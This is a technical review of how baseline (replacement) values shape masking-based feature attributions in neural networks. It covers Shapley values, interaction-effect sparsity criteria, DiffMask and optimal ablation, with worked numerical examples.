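# Learned baseline values for masking-based attribution in neural networks

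## How a replacement value shapes an attribution score

A feature attribution method assigns each input variable of a trained model a score for its influence on one output. An input variable is any unit whose value the method can replace separately, such as a column of a table, a pixel or patch of an image, a token of text, or a measurement at one time step. A clinic that uses a neural network to predict a patient's risk might use attribution scores to see whether age or blood pressure accounts for a high prediction. Many of these methods work by masking, which means they replace a variable's actual value with another, called the baseline value, run the network again and record how much the output changes.

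The score therefore depends on the baseline value as well as the network. Practitioners usually set the baseline by convention to zero, the average of the data or a blurred copy of the image, and each has a known weakness. A learned baseline instead comes from an optimisation procedure that searches for the values that best meet a stated objective on the network being explained.

### Masking in place of removal

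One cannot delete a variable from the input of a network with a fixed input size and observe how the output changes. The first layer multiplies a vector of n numbers by a matrix with n columns, and a vector of n − 1 numbers does not fit. One could train a separate network for every subset of the variables, but n variables have 2ⁿ subsets. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) argue more fundamentally, in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, that the separate networks have no tie to the original one, so their outputs hardly explain it. If a network is trained from the start on inputs with gaps, zero can come to work as a marker of absence, but this does not help with a network that already exists.

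Masking keeps the input at full length. Let N = {1, …, n} be the set of all variables, x the input to be explained, S the variables that stay, and b = (b₁, …, bₙ) the baseline values. The masked sample $x_S$ has the entries

$$(x_S)_i = x_i \ \text{ if } i \in S, \qquad (x_S)_i = b_i \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The value function $v(x_S)$ is the network's output on this masked sample, or a score computed from it, such as the log-odds of the correct class. *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis*, a 2025 paper on faults in chip production, gives a three-variable example in which only variable 3 is absent, so the network f receives x₁, x₂ and the population mean of x₃. $v(x_N)$ is the output on the original input, and $v(x_\emptyset)$ is the output on the baseline values alone.

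Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, state that if the variables outside S are truly removed, two inputs that agree on S must produce the same $v(x_S)$, whatever their other values. Replacing those variables with values from a fixed vector b meets this condition, because the masked sample no longer contains the original values. But the condition does not limit what information b itself introduces. An ordinary network has no input value that means "missing", so it processes a baseline value of 0 exactly as it processes a measured 0.

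### One function, two baselines

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, is the most common way to turn the outputs on masked samples into scores. It was designed to divide a payoff among players who can form any coalition. Here the variables are the players and v is the payoff:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - v(x_S)\bigr]$$

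The bracketed term is the change in output when variable i switches from its baseline value to its actual value while the variables in S are present. The weights make $\phi_i$ the average of this change over all orders in which the variables can be switched on one at a time. The scores sum to $v(x_N) - v(x_\emptyset)$.

With two variables each weight is ½, and the arithmetic fits in a few lines. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, test their method on a function that contains the following term (its variables are renumbered here):

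$$f(x_1, x_2) = -1.98\,x_2\,(x_1 - 0.94), \qquad x = (1, 1)$$

| | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0.94, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither variable present | 0 | 0 |
| Only x₁ present | 0 | 0 |
| Only x₂ present | 1.86 | 0 |
| Both present | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | −0.99 | −0.06 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0.87 | −0.06 |

For x₂ under the zero baseline, the two changes are 1.86 − 0 and −0.12 − 0, and half their sum is 0.87. Under the other baseline, the changes are 0 and −0.12, and half their sum is −0.06. The function, the input and the total are the same in both columns, but the score of x₂ changes sign and the score of x₁ grows more than sixteenfold.

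Ren and colleagues regard 0.94 as the correct baseline value for x₁ because it switches the whole term off, and they argue that x₂ should have a negative score because its coefficient is negative. But the score from the zero baseline is still calculated correctly, since raising x₂ from 0 to 1 with x₁ at 0 raises the output by 1.86. The two columns measure changes from different starting points, so anyone who favors one column needs a reason to prefer its starting point.

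Trained networks show the same effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a case in which zero and mean baselines gave scores of opposite sign for most variables, with the same model and input. The effect does not always appear in summary measures. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that solve physical equations, compared zero and mean baselines on two problems and found little difference in how faithful the attributions were to the model. However, it scored each attribution against its own baseline, so two attributions could score equally well and still disagree. The paper recommends reporting the baseline with every attribution, because changing the baseline changes what the attribution measures.

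### Occlusion, learned masks and integrated gradients

Occlusion masks one variable or patch and leaves the rest unchanged. Its score is $v(x_N) - v(x_{N \setminus \{i\}})$, one of the differences that the Shapley value averages. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a picture and monitored an image classifier's output to test whether it located the object or relied on the surroundings. The size and colour of the square both affect the scores. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) tries squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settles on 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. In the example above, occlusion gives x₂ a score of −0.12 under both baselines, while the score of x₁ goes from −0.12 to −1.98 when its baseline value drops from 0.94 to 0. Occlusion doesn't measure the effect of x₂ when x₁ is masked, so it misses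 the positive effect that dominates the Shapley value.

Learning a mask replaces the one-at-a-time search with an optimisation over all variables at once. Each variable gets a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, and the network runs on the mixture mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)bᵢ. Gradient descent adjusts the mask, with a penalty on its extent. Fong and Vedaldi developed the approach for images and looked for the smallest deletion that changes the prediction. Later versions look for the smallest region that is enough to preserve it. In the basic method, the baseline values stay fixed and determine what counts as a deletion. If bᵢ equals xᵢ, the mask has no effect on that variable, even if the network relies on it heavily.

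Integrated gradients multiplies the difference xᵢ − bᵢ by the average derivative of the output with respect to variable i along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x, so it needs no masked samples. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³, the input (5, 1) and a zero baseline, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports integrated gradients scores of 180 and 36, compared with Shapley values of 170 and 46.

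### The usual replacements and their weaknesses

**Zero** takes little computation and needs no data, but its meaning depends on how someone chose to encode the variable. In a linear model described by Chen and colleagues, a male person's gender receives a score of 0 if male is encoded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that encodes male as 1. For other variables, zero has a meaning that makes it a poor baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), give the example of blood sugar, where a level of 0 would be fatal and so is a poor stand-in for "not measured". A patient who did have that level would get a score of 0 for it, because the actual value and the baseline value are the same. Black pixels also score 0 against a black baseline, even when they are part of the object, as with a killer whale. For some physical quantities, such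 as permeability and density, zero is not an admissible value.

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) still defend the all-zero image, arguing that black is the natural reference for a picture because pixel values count up from 0. They also observe that an object detector produces boxes and class scores even when its input is entirely black. A black image may therefore not be a neutral input for the network, even if it is a natural reference for pixel values.

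**The mean** over the data solves the encoding problem in Chen and colleagues' linear model, since the gender score is then the same under either encoding. But the mean of a yes-or-no variable is a fraction that no real case contains, and the mean of categories without an order has no interpretation. In images, a mean baseline undervalues regions that resemble the average, and Ren and colleagues add that scattered grey patches can form new edges, to which the network may respond. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, so the choice between zero, mean and median can change what the attribution is about.

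**Blur** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The result looks natural and, to a human eye, resembles a loss of information. Blur removes fine detail but leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable, so a pixel that resembles its neighbours gets less credit than one that stands out from them. It also fails the condition of Covert and colleagues, because the blurred value depends on the pixels it replaces.

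**Draws from the marginal distribution** give up the search for a single good value. The method takes the absent variables from other rows of the data, runs the network on each combination and averages the outputs:

$$v(x_S) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\, x^{(k)}_{N \setminus S}\bigr)$$

The resulting Shapley values equal the average of the scores that each row would give as a fixed baseline. (This average is not conditioned on the variables that remain, although the wafer paper calls it a "conditional expectation".) Because the draws ignore $x_S$, they can combine one patient's low weight with another's very high body mass index, giving the network an input unlike any in its training data. Chen and colleagues accept this weakness for some purposes, because marginal draws show which variables the model's formula uses.

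**Draws from the conditional distribution** avoid the impossible patients by taking the absent variables only from values that are likely given the ones present, so that $v(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. But they also spread credit to correlated variables, including ones that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten variables, but the conditional method gave non-zero scores to the other seven. This can help an auditor who suspects that a model uses a protected attribute through its correlates, but it is misleading about how the model computes its output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that for perfectly correlated variables, the Shapley values from the two kinds of draw can differ by an arbitrary factor.

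The conditional distribution is also typically unknown (*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). Averaging over matching rows fails quickly because very few people in any data set are, for example, exactly 5.879 feet tall. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if no other row shares any value with the input, every variable receives the same score regardless of the model. Researchers therefore assume a Gaussian distribution, train a generative model to supply the missing values, or train a surrogate network to predict the average output directly. Each approach adds an error that is hard to measure because the true distribution is known only for synthetic data.

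### What an optimiser can learn

A learned baseline can be a constant, stored as a vector b whose entries the optimiser adjusts, or a function, usually a second network that takes the input and returns replacement values. A shared baseline uses the same values for every input, while a per-input baseline uses values that a function computes, or the optimiser fits, for each one. Ren and colleagues allow both shared and per-input constants. The choice matters for the condition on removal because a per-input baseline can depend on the values it replaces, if the procedure that produces it has access to them, whereas a shared constant cannot depend on the values it replaces in a particular input.

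Some methods fit the baseline first and then use it like any other fixed vector in an attribution method such as the Shapley value. Others optimise the baseline and a mask together under one objective, so the choice of which variables to replace and the values that replace them affect each other.

The literature offers four criteria for optimising baseline values. Ren and colleagues prefer values that leave the fewest interaction effects, which are parts of the output due to several variables acting jointly. A preservation objective favours values that allow heavy masking without changing the network's original prediction. The third criterion is neutrality, which Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define as an output that gives every class the same probability. The fourth is plausibility for the given input, for which a generative model can replace the masked variables with values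 that fit the unmasked ones.

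## Defining an absent input by the interactions that remain

Ren and colleagues count a variable as absent when its baseline value removes every joint effect that the variable takes part in and creates no new ones. For example, a baseline value of 0.94 for x₁ makes the function −1.98x₂(x₁ − 0.94) zero for any value of x₂. The baseline value doesn't have to look natural to a person or resemble the training data. They measure joint effects with a quantity from cooperative game theory.

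### Splitting the output into interaction effects

The interaction effect of a set S is the part of the output that appears only when all the variables in S are present together. For two variables, it is what remains of the joint output after subtracting the outputs with only one variable present:

$$I(\{1,2\}) = v(x_{\{1,2\}}) - v(x_{\{1\}}) - v(x_{\{2\}}) + v(x_\emptyset)$$

The last term has a plus sign because the two subtractions remove the starting output twice. For a set of any size, the signs alternate with the size of the subset:

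$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T)$$

Game theorists call I(S) the Harsanyi dividend, and mathematicians call it the Möbius coefficient. *SPEX* (2025), which presents a method for finding interactions in language models, equates the two. The order of an effect is the number of variables in S. The effect of the empty set is v(x_∅), the network's output when every input variable is set to its baseline value.

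Ren and colleagues call a set with such an effect a causal pattern and interpret it as a logical AND. In their example, a classifier recognises a bird's head from the forehead, eyes and beak together, so masking any one of the three removes the effect of the whole set. "Causal" here refers to how masking changes the network's output, not to causes in the world that the data describe.

Their Theorem 1 states that the effects add up to the output on every masked sample:

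$$v(x_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N$$

The proof substitutes the definition of I(T) and collects the terms. If a subset L of S has d fewer variables than S, the coefficient of v(x_L) is a sum of binomial numbers with alternating signs, which equals (1 − 1)^d = 0. Only v(x_S) remains, with coefficient 1. The proof uses no property of the network or the baseline. Any list of 2ⁿ outputs can be decomposed exactly into 2ⁿ effects, so the theorem, which Ren and colleagues label "faithfulness", holds for both good and bad baselines.

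Theorem 2, which goes back to Harsanyi, connects the effects to the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

Each effect is split equally among the variables in its set. This is because an AND effect appears when the last member of its set is switched on, and if the variables are switched on one at a time in random order, each member is equally likely to be last. For the function at the start of this section, with input (1, 1) and a zero baseline, the effects are 1.86 for {2} and −1.98 for {1, 2}. Splitting the second effect gives the earlier scores, −0.99 for x₁ and 1.86 − 0.99 = 0.87 for x₂. If the baseline value of x₁ is 0.94 instead, only one effect remains, −0.12, and each variable gets half of it.

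### The baseline with the fewest salient effects

A poor baseline can leave part of an effect in place. Suppose a complete bird's head adds 10 points to the score for "bird", but blurring the forehead leaves enough of it visible for the network to add 4 points. The formula then assigns 6 points to the set of forehead, eyes and beak, and 4 points to the eyes and beak, as if the network also responded to those two parts without the forehead. Baseline values can also create new effects. If black patches replace all three parts, they may form a line that the network responds to.

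Ren and colleagues therefore define the optimal baseline as the one that leaves the fewest salient effects, meaning those larger than a threshold τ:

$$b^* = \arg\min_b \sum_x \bigl|\{S \subseteq N : |I(S \mid x, b)| > \tau\}\bigr|$$

The outer sum runs over a set of inputs, and the count for each input runs over all 2ⁿ subsets. This takes too much computation for most networks, so the training loss penalises the effects of small sets instead.

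They illustrate the definition with f(x_p, x_q) = w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3) at the input (3, 4):

| | Baseline (2, 3) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output, neither variable present | 0 | 2w |
| Output, only x_p present | 0 | −2w |
| Output, only x_q present | 0 | −w |
| Output, both present | w | w |
| I(∅) | 0 | 2w |
| I({p}) | 0 | −4w |
| I({q}) | 0 | −3w |
| I({p, q}) | w | 6w |
| Shapley value of x_p | w/2 | −w |
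| Shapley value of x_q | w/2 | 0 |

Ren and colleagues call the scores in the right-hand column incorrect, although those scores correctly divide the fall in output from 2w to w. The argument against the baseline (1, 1) has to be that it produces four effects instead of one.

The extra effects come from multiplying out the product. Write δ_j for the value that makes the factor of variable j zero, here 2 and 3. Each factor x_j − δ_j equals (x_j − b_j) + (b_j − δ_j), so if S is the full set of variables in the product, every subset L of S receives the effect

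$$I(L) = w \prod_{j \in L} (x_j - b_j) \prod_{j \in S \setminus L} (b_j - \delta_j)$$

For L = {p} this is w · 2 · (−2) = −4w, as in the table. If a variable has the correct baseline value, b_j − δ_j is zero, so every set that omits the variable has zero effect. Sets that omit a variable with a wrong baseline value can have nonzero effects, so m wrong values turn a single effect into as many as 2^m, as Theorem 3 states.

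Theorem 4 gives the number of effects of each order that appear when an interaction among the variables in S is computed with m wrong baseline values. The number of order k is the binomial coefficient "m choose k − |S| + m". For a product of five variables with two wrong values, this gives one effect of order 3, two of order 4 and one of order 5. All the additional effects have a lower order than the original one. The most effects appear when every baseline value is wrong. For example, if every input in x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ equals 1, a baseline of zeros leaves one effect of size 1, while a baseline of 0.5 for every variable leaves 32 effects of size 1/32, including that of the empty set.

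The theorems cover a single product in which every factor has its own zero. A variable in a trained network may take part in several joint effects that vanish at different values, and then no baseline value removes them all. Ren and colleagues give the example

$$y = \bigl(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigr)P + \bigl(a+\tfrac{1}{2}\bigr)Q + f, \qquad P = (b-3)(c+2), \quad Q = (d-3)(e+2)$$

and treat 0.5 and −0.5 as equally good baseline values for a. Either one leaves one of the two products intact and splits the other in two. But the scores can differ sharply. At a = 0, b = d = 4 and c = e = −1, with b, c, d and e at their correct baseline values, a scores −1/3 under the baseline value 0.5 and +1/3 under −0.5. The count of effects gives no reason to prefer either sign. In one of their accuracy tests, the authors leave out variables with such conflicts.

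### How few interactions trained networks have

The definition rests on the claim that a trained network's output depends on a small number of AND relations between input variables. An absent variable cannot take part in any relation, so proper masking should remove the relations it belongs to and add none. Because wrong baseline values split one relation into many, Ren and colleagues use Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, to infer that the baseline with the fewest effects reveals the relations the network actually uses.

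The authors report that fewer than 100 salient effects are usually enough to approximate the output on all the masked samples of an input. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts*, from the same group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, derive sparsity from three assumptions:

- Effects above some order M are zero.
- The average output, measured from v(x_∅), does not fall as more variables are present.
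- This average does not drop too steeply under masking. With m′ variables present, it is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m present, for some constant p.

Under these assumptions, the number of salient effects of each order is at most roughly proportional to n^(p+δ)/(τ|η|), where δ is a correction term and η is the share of the effects of that order that remains after positive and negative ones cancel. If p is small, there are far fewer salient effects than possible sets, unless the cancellation is almost complete. No theorem guarantees that p is small, so it was measured.

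They tested three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each sentence as the input variables. The estimates of p were about 0.9 to 1.5. Of the 1,024 possible effects, 29 to 51 were salient on average, depending on the model, compared with a theoretical bound of 184 to 293. Between 10 and 15 percent of the sentences violated the assumption that the average output rises with the number of words present. The average number of salient effects was higher for these sentences, at 43 to 80, but still a small fraction of the total. The assumptions are therefore sufficient for sparsity but not necessary.

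The spread around the averages is wide. For the smallest model, the mean was 29 and the standard deviation was 52. The threshold also matters, because an effect counted as salient only if it exceeded 5 percent of the largest one. About 970 effects just below that threshold could add up to more than forty times the largest effect. But the measured strengths fall roughly exponentially, which makes it more reasonable to ignore the weak effects. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) also treats them as noise.

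Ten words are a small set of variables, and the results for images are limited in a similar way. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) reports about 22 salient effects per image of a handwritten digit and 46 per small colour photograph, after selecting a limited number of image patches to keep the computation feasible. These counts include both AND and OR relations. Sparsity also describes only one input at a time. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* notes that different inputs may activate different sets of patterns, so the network as a whole could have many more patterns than any single input activates.

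Some functions are not sparse, and Ren, Gao and colleagues list several. Random noise in the output spreads over all the effects, and its variance is larger in effects that involve more variables. Periodic outputs, such as a sine, also yield many effects, as do tasks that depend on every variable, such as deciding whether a binary sequence contains an odd number of ones. A more ordinary case is an OR relation, where a network recognises sky if any one of many patches is blue. If there are ten patches, all blue, and the baseline is not blue, this one OR relation becomes 1,023 AND effects.

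Ren, Gao and colleagues reply that one can treat the sky as a single concept and remove it before counting, and that the other cases violate their assumptions or do not resemble normal classification. Treating the sky this way means the description no longer uses only AND relations. The group's later work adds OR relations explicitly, and *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) finds that the combined description is sparser than the original. But *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* acknowledges that nobody had yet proved sparsity for the two kinds of relation together.

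Two more recent papers, *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), restate the original three conditions. *Learning to Understand* (2024), on algorithms for computing the decomposition, gives separate support by showing that many real-world functions have few non-zero effects, mostly of low order. In several of its examples, a sparse set of effects was up to twice as faithful to the function as Shapley values with the same number of terms.

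These results make sparsity a reasonable working assumption for many classifiers, but they depend on the baseline as well as the network. Every effect is computed from masked samples, and the assumptions about average output also concern masked samples, so a different baseline can make the same network look more or less sparse. The definition uses this dependence to choose a baseline, so a sparse result under one baseline cannot by itself show that the network has only those interactions.

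### Absence as a lack of interaction

Ren and colleagues compared a normal image with white noise to support the link between absence and interaction. The effects had an average strength of 5.53 for the image and 0.23 for the noise. This fits the idea that an input with little information triggers few patterns. But the definition depends on the converse, that a value triggering few patterns carries little information, and the comparison does not establish that.

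A baseline can minimize the number of nonzero effects without removing any information from the input. Ren and colleagues allow each input x to have its own baseline b, so b can equal x. Every masked sample is then identical to the original input, and all effects except that of the empty set are exactly zero. The objective contains no term that rules out this baseline.

A shared baseline cannot equal many different inputs, but it can still match the value of an individual variable in many of them. If a variable is zero in 95 percent of the rows, masking it with a baseline value of zero leaves it unchanged in those rows, so all its measured effects there disappear. A low interaction count can therefore mean either that masking has disabled an interaction or that it has replaced a value with itself.

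Counting the remaining interactions also fails to determine a baseline value for a variable that acts alone. One of Ren and colleagues' test functions contains the term 1.15(x₅ − 0.91), and x₅ appears nowhere else. At x₅ = 1, they take 0.10 as the correct score, based on a baseline value of 0.91, and list the score of 1.15 from a zero baseline as incorrect. Yet both baseline values leave exactly one non-empty effect, that of {5}. The term is also equal to 1.15x₅ − 1.0465, so 0.91 stands out only because of how the constants are grouped. Counting the effect of the empty set would favour 0.91 in this function, but adding a constant to the output would then change the preferred baseline value, even though x₅ would affect the output exactly as before. For another set of test functions, Ren and colleagues assign no correct baseline value to variables that act alone.

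A rival view treats an absent variable as unknown. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2021) requires masked samples to resemble real data, arguing that explanations based on unrealistic samples are often incorrect and can hide a model's dependence on sensitive variables. Ren and colleagues respond that networks differ in their internal logic, so a value that looks unusual to a person does not necessarily trigger unusual features.

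That is possible, but the value that switches off an interaction may also lie far from any training example. In the product above, (2, 3) is the best baseline even if no real case has x_p near 2. This is not a problem for someone who wants to know which terms of a formula are active, but a doctor who wants to know how a prediction would change without a test result has less reason to accept such a baseline.

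### The simplest account

Ren and colleagues apply Occam's razor directly to the function

$$f(x) = 3.2x_1x_2 + 1.5x_3(x_4 - 1)$$

One can also write the function as 3.2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃x₄ − 1.5x₃, which has three patterns where the first version has two. The paper uses the first version because it has fewer patterns, and so gives x₄ a baseline value of 1. Both formulas give the same output for every input, so no experiment on the function could show that one is its real structure and the other is not.

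The choice of baseline value changes the scores. At the input (1, 1, 1, 0), with a baseline value of 1 for x₄ and 0 for the other variables, x₃ and x₄ share an effect of −1.5 and receive −0.75 each. If the baseline value of x₄ is 0 instead, x₃ receives the full −1.5 and x₄ receives nothing. Each baseline leaves two effects at this input, so the preference for 1 comes from other inputs, where a baseline value of 0 leaves more effects.

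Simplicity also depends on the terms in which one describes the function. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a method for explaining language models, assumes that few terms are needed in the Fourier representation, which replaces AND relations with parities. Each term changes sign according to whether an odd or even number of variables from a given set is present:

$$v(x_S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

A single Fourier term on t variables can require interaction effects for all 2^t subsets of those variables. The parity of ten variables needs one Fourier term but 1,024 interaction effects. Conversely, a single AND of ten variables needs 1,024 Fourier terms. This weakens the inference from a short description to the network's real logic, although *ProxySPEX* does not present it as a criticism of Ren and colleagues. The length of a description depends on whether one counts ANDs, ORs or parities, and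 a different choice may favour a different baseline.

### A test on logical OR

A small example tests the definition in a case where its answer is easy to judge. An alarm with two detectors sounds if either is triggered. Its output is x₁ OR x₂, where 1 means "triggered" for an input and "sounding" for the output. The table lists the non-empty interaction effects for all four input combinations under two baselines. The calculation is new and follows from the formulas above.

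| Input | Output | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | none | I({1, 2}) = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | I({1}) = 1 | none |
| (0, 1) | 1 | I({2}) = 1 | none |
| (1, 1) | 1 | I({1}) = 1, I({2}) = 1, I({1, 2}) = −1 | none |
| Non-empty effects | | 5 | 1 |
| All effects, with the empty set | | 5 | 5 |

If only non-empty sets count, (1, 1) is the best baseline by a wide margin. The mixed baselines (0, 1) and (1, 0) leave three effects each. This result agrees with the rule for products, because x₁ OR x₂ equals 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), and each factor is zero when its variable is 1. It also agrees with the labels for one of the paper's test functions, which contains the term −sigmoid(3x₆ + 3x₇ + 3x₈ − 1.5). The sigmoid exceeds one half when any of the three variables is 1, and the labeled correct baseline value is 1 for all three.

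For the input (1, 0), only the first detector is triggered and the alarm sounds. Under the baseline (1, 1), masking a detector means setting it to "triggered", so the alarm sounds in every masked sample. Both detectors therefore receive a score of 0, although the first one alone produces the output. The baseline (0, 0) gives the first detector a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. The sparser baseline, (1, 1), gives nonzero scores only when the alarm is silent, in which case each detector receives −½.

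Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, report that Shapley-based scores, even when computed exactly, can misrepresent the relative influence of variables in some models. They discuss alternatives based on abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of variables whose values guarantee the output. For the input (1, 0), the only such set contains the first detector, and finding it requires no baseline.

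The advantage of (1, 1) disappears if the empty set is also counted. The alarm sounds at (1, 1), so the empty set has an effect of 1 for each of the four inputs, and the two baselines tie at five. The paper's formula includes the empty set, and its product example lists the empty set among the four patterns. Ren, Gao and colleagues instead subtract v(x_∅) from every output first, which makes the effect of the empty set zero and keeps (1, 1) ahead.

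The optimal baseline also depends on how often each input occurs, because the definition sums over the data. Suppose 97 of 100 recorded inputs are (0, 0) and the other three are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The baseline (0, 0) still leaves five non-empty effects, but (1, 1) now leaves 97, so the optimal baseline is (0, 0) even though the alarm works the same way.

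## Constants learned by preserving the model's prediction

One can also choose the baseline value that disturbs the network's predictions least, rather than counting interactions. The argument for this is that every constant removes the same information, the variable's actual value, so if one constant disturbs the predictions more than another, the extra disturbance must come from the constant itself. An early method of this kind learned a baseline together with a mask over the tokens of a text, and a later one defined a variable as absent when it is set to the least disruptive constant.

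### One vector for every masked token

DiffMask, short for "differentiable masking", explains a language model's output by masking as many input tokens as possible while the output stays nearly the same. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, applied it to BERT, a language model that they used to classify the sentiment of sentences and to find answers in a passage. Such a model represents each token by a vector called an embedding. A small second network, the mask predictor, reads the model's internal activations and outputs a number zᵢ between 0 and 1 for each token. The model then runs again on the embeddings

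$$\hat{x}_i = z_i\, x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b$$

The learned baseline b is a single vector that replaces masked tokens at every position. Multiplying the masked embeddings by zero instead would mean assuming that the zero vector carries no information, which De Cao and colleagues call a strong assumption about the geometry of the embedding space. They suspect the same assumption explains why integrated gradients, computed from a zero baseline, showed no clear pattern in their question-answering examples.

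No labels show which tokens the model needs, so the mask predictor and the baseline learn from two competing demands. One is to leave as few tokens unmasked as possible. With φ for the weights of the mask predictor, the count of unmasked tokens is

$$\mathcal{L}_0(\phi, b \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[z_i \neq 0]$$

The other demand is that the output on the masked text stays within a margin m of the original output, for every text in the data set 𝒟:

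$$\min_{\phi,\, b} \; \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}_0(\phi, b \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\bigl[f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat{x})\bigr] \le m$$

D is a divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. De Cao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence with a margin of 0.5 for sentiment and 1 for question answering. These margins are loose, because if the model originally gives a class a probability of 1, a divergence of 0.5 still allows that probability to fall to e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent.

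An optimiser cannot usually solve such a constrained problem directly, so DiffMask turns the constraint into a penalty, λ(D − m), and adjusts the weight λ during training. The weight rises while the divergence D between the outputs exceeds the margin m. Because the same λ applies to the whole data set, the penalty controls the total divergence, and individual texts can exceed the margin.

The count of unmasked tokens has no useful gradient, so training samples each mask value at random, with a positive probability of drawing exactly 0. Only an exact 0 hides a token completely, since any other value lets some of the original embedding through. A token's final score is the probability that its mask value is not 0.

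On the sentiment task, masking 46.3 percent of the input tokens left the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, almost unchanged (37.9 percent before and 38.3 after). Across five training runs, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.05. These results suggest that the mask predictor finds tokens that the model can do without. They are weaker evidence that b is a good substitute for a token that matters, because the predictor learns to use b where it does little harm. Using b to compute Shapley values would also put it in place of important tokens, where training seldom tested it. The baseline also has to be learned from a varied data set, because DiffMask masks every hidden state when fitted to a single example.

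### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, formally justify using the least damaging constant. "Ablation" means disabling part of a network, usually by overwriting its value. They ask how well the network could have performed without that part if everything else stayed the same. Most of their experiments concern internal components, but their definition also covers token embeddings and other input variables.

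Overwriting a value can harm the prediction by removing the information that the original value carried (deletion) or by inserting new information through the replacement (spoofing). If a clinic's network receives an age of 30 for a patient of 70, it may treat the patient as a younger person. If it receives an age of 5 next to a record of forty years of smoking, the conflict may produce an output unlike any that the network gives for real patients. These effects are both spoofing, and they don't measure how much the network relies on the patient's age.

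Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that receives only two inputs and assigns them to different classes with certainty, based on a single component. Without this component's information, the classifier should give each class a probability of one half, and the KL divergence from the original output would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of one, and the divergence is infinite.

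They consider this distinction more precise than the usual warning about out-of-distribution inputs. Masked samples don't have to be realistic to avoid spoofing, because an unusual replacement doesn't spoof if the rest of the network treats it like the original value. Realism isn't sufficient either, since an ordinary value can spoof by making one input look like another.

Li and Janson require the replacement to be statistically independent of the input, so that it carries no information about the original value. They call this total ablation. Zero, the mean and draws from the marginal distribution meet the requirement. Adding noise to the original value does not, because the sum still depends on that value. Draws from the conditional distribution also fail, because they depend on the remaining variables. The requirement is stricter than the condition of Covert and colleagues, which allows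 such dependence. One argument for the stricter rule is that a generative model can improve the masked prediction by making inferences that the network itself may never make, such as inferring a missing age from a patient's other data.

Li and Janson argue that DiffMask falls short of total ablation because its baseline differs for each text and so contains information about the masked tokens. This conflicts with De Cao and colleagues' objective, which fits one baseline b to the whole data set. But another objection, which Li and Janson raise against a later method with a shared baseline, does apply to DiffMask. The mask predictor receives the tokens it masks as input, so the output can still depend on them through the choice of which ones to hide.

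### The constant with the smallest loss

Let f(a, X₋ᵢ) be the network's output when variable i takes the value a and all other variables keep their actual values. The average loss from using a as the replacement is

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(a, X_{-i}),\, f(X)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The loss ℒ compares the new output with the network's original output, usually by KL divergence in the language experiments. Li and Janson prefer the original output to the correct labels as the target because, on a narrow task, a network with parts disabled can match the labels better than the full network does. Searching for the best score on the labels could therefore discard mechanisms that shape the full network's predictions.

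The optimal constant is the value with the smallest average loss:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \, g(a)$$

The loss gap of a replacement method is the increase in loss it causes. The original network has zero loss when compared with itself, so a fixed constant a has gap g(a), and the optimal gap is g(a\*).

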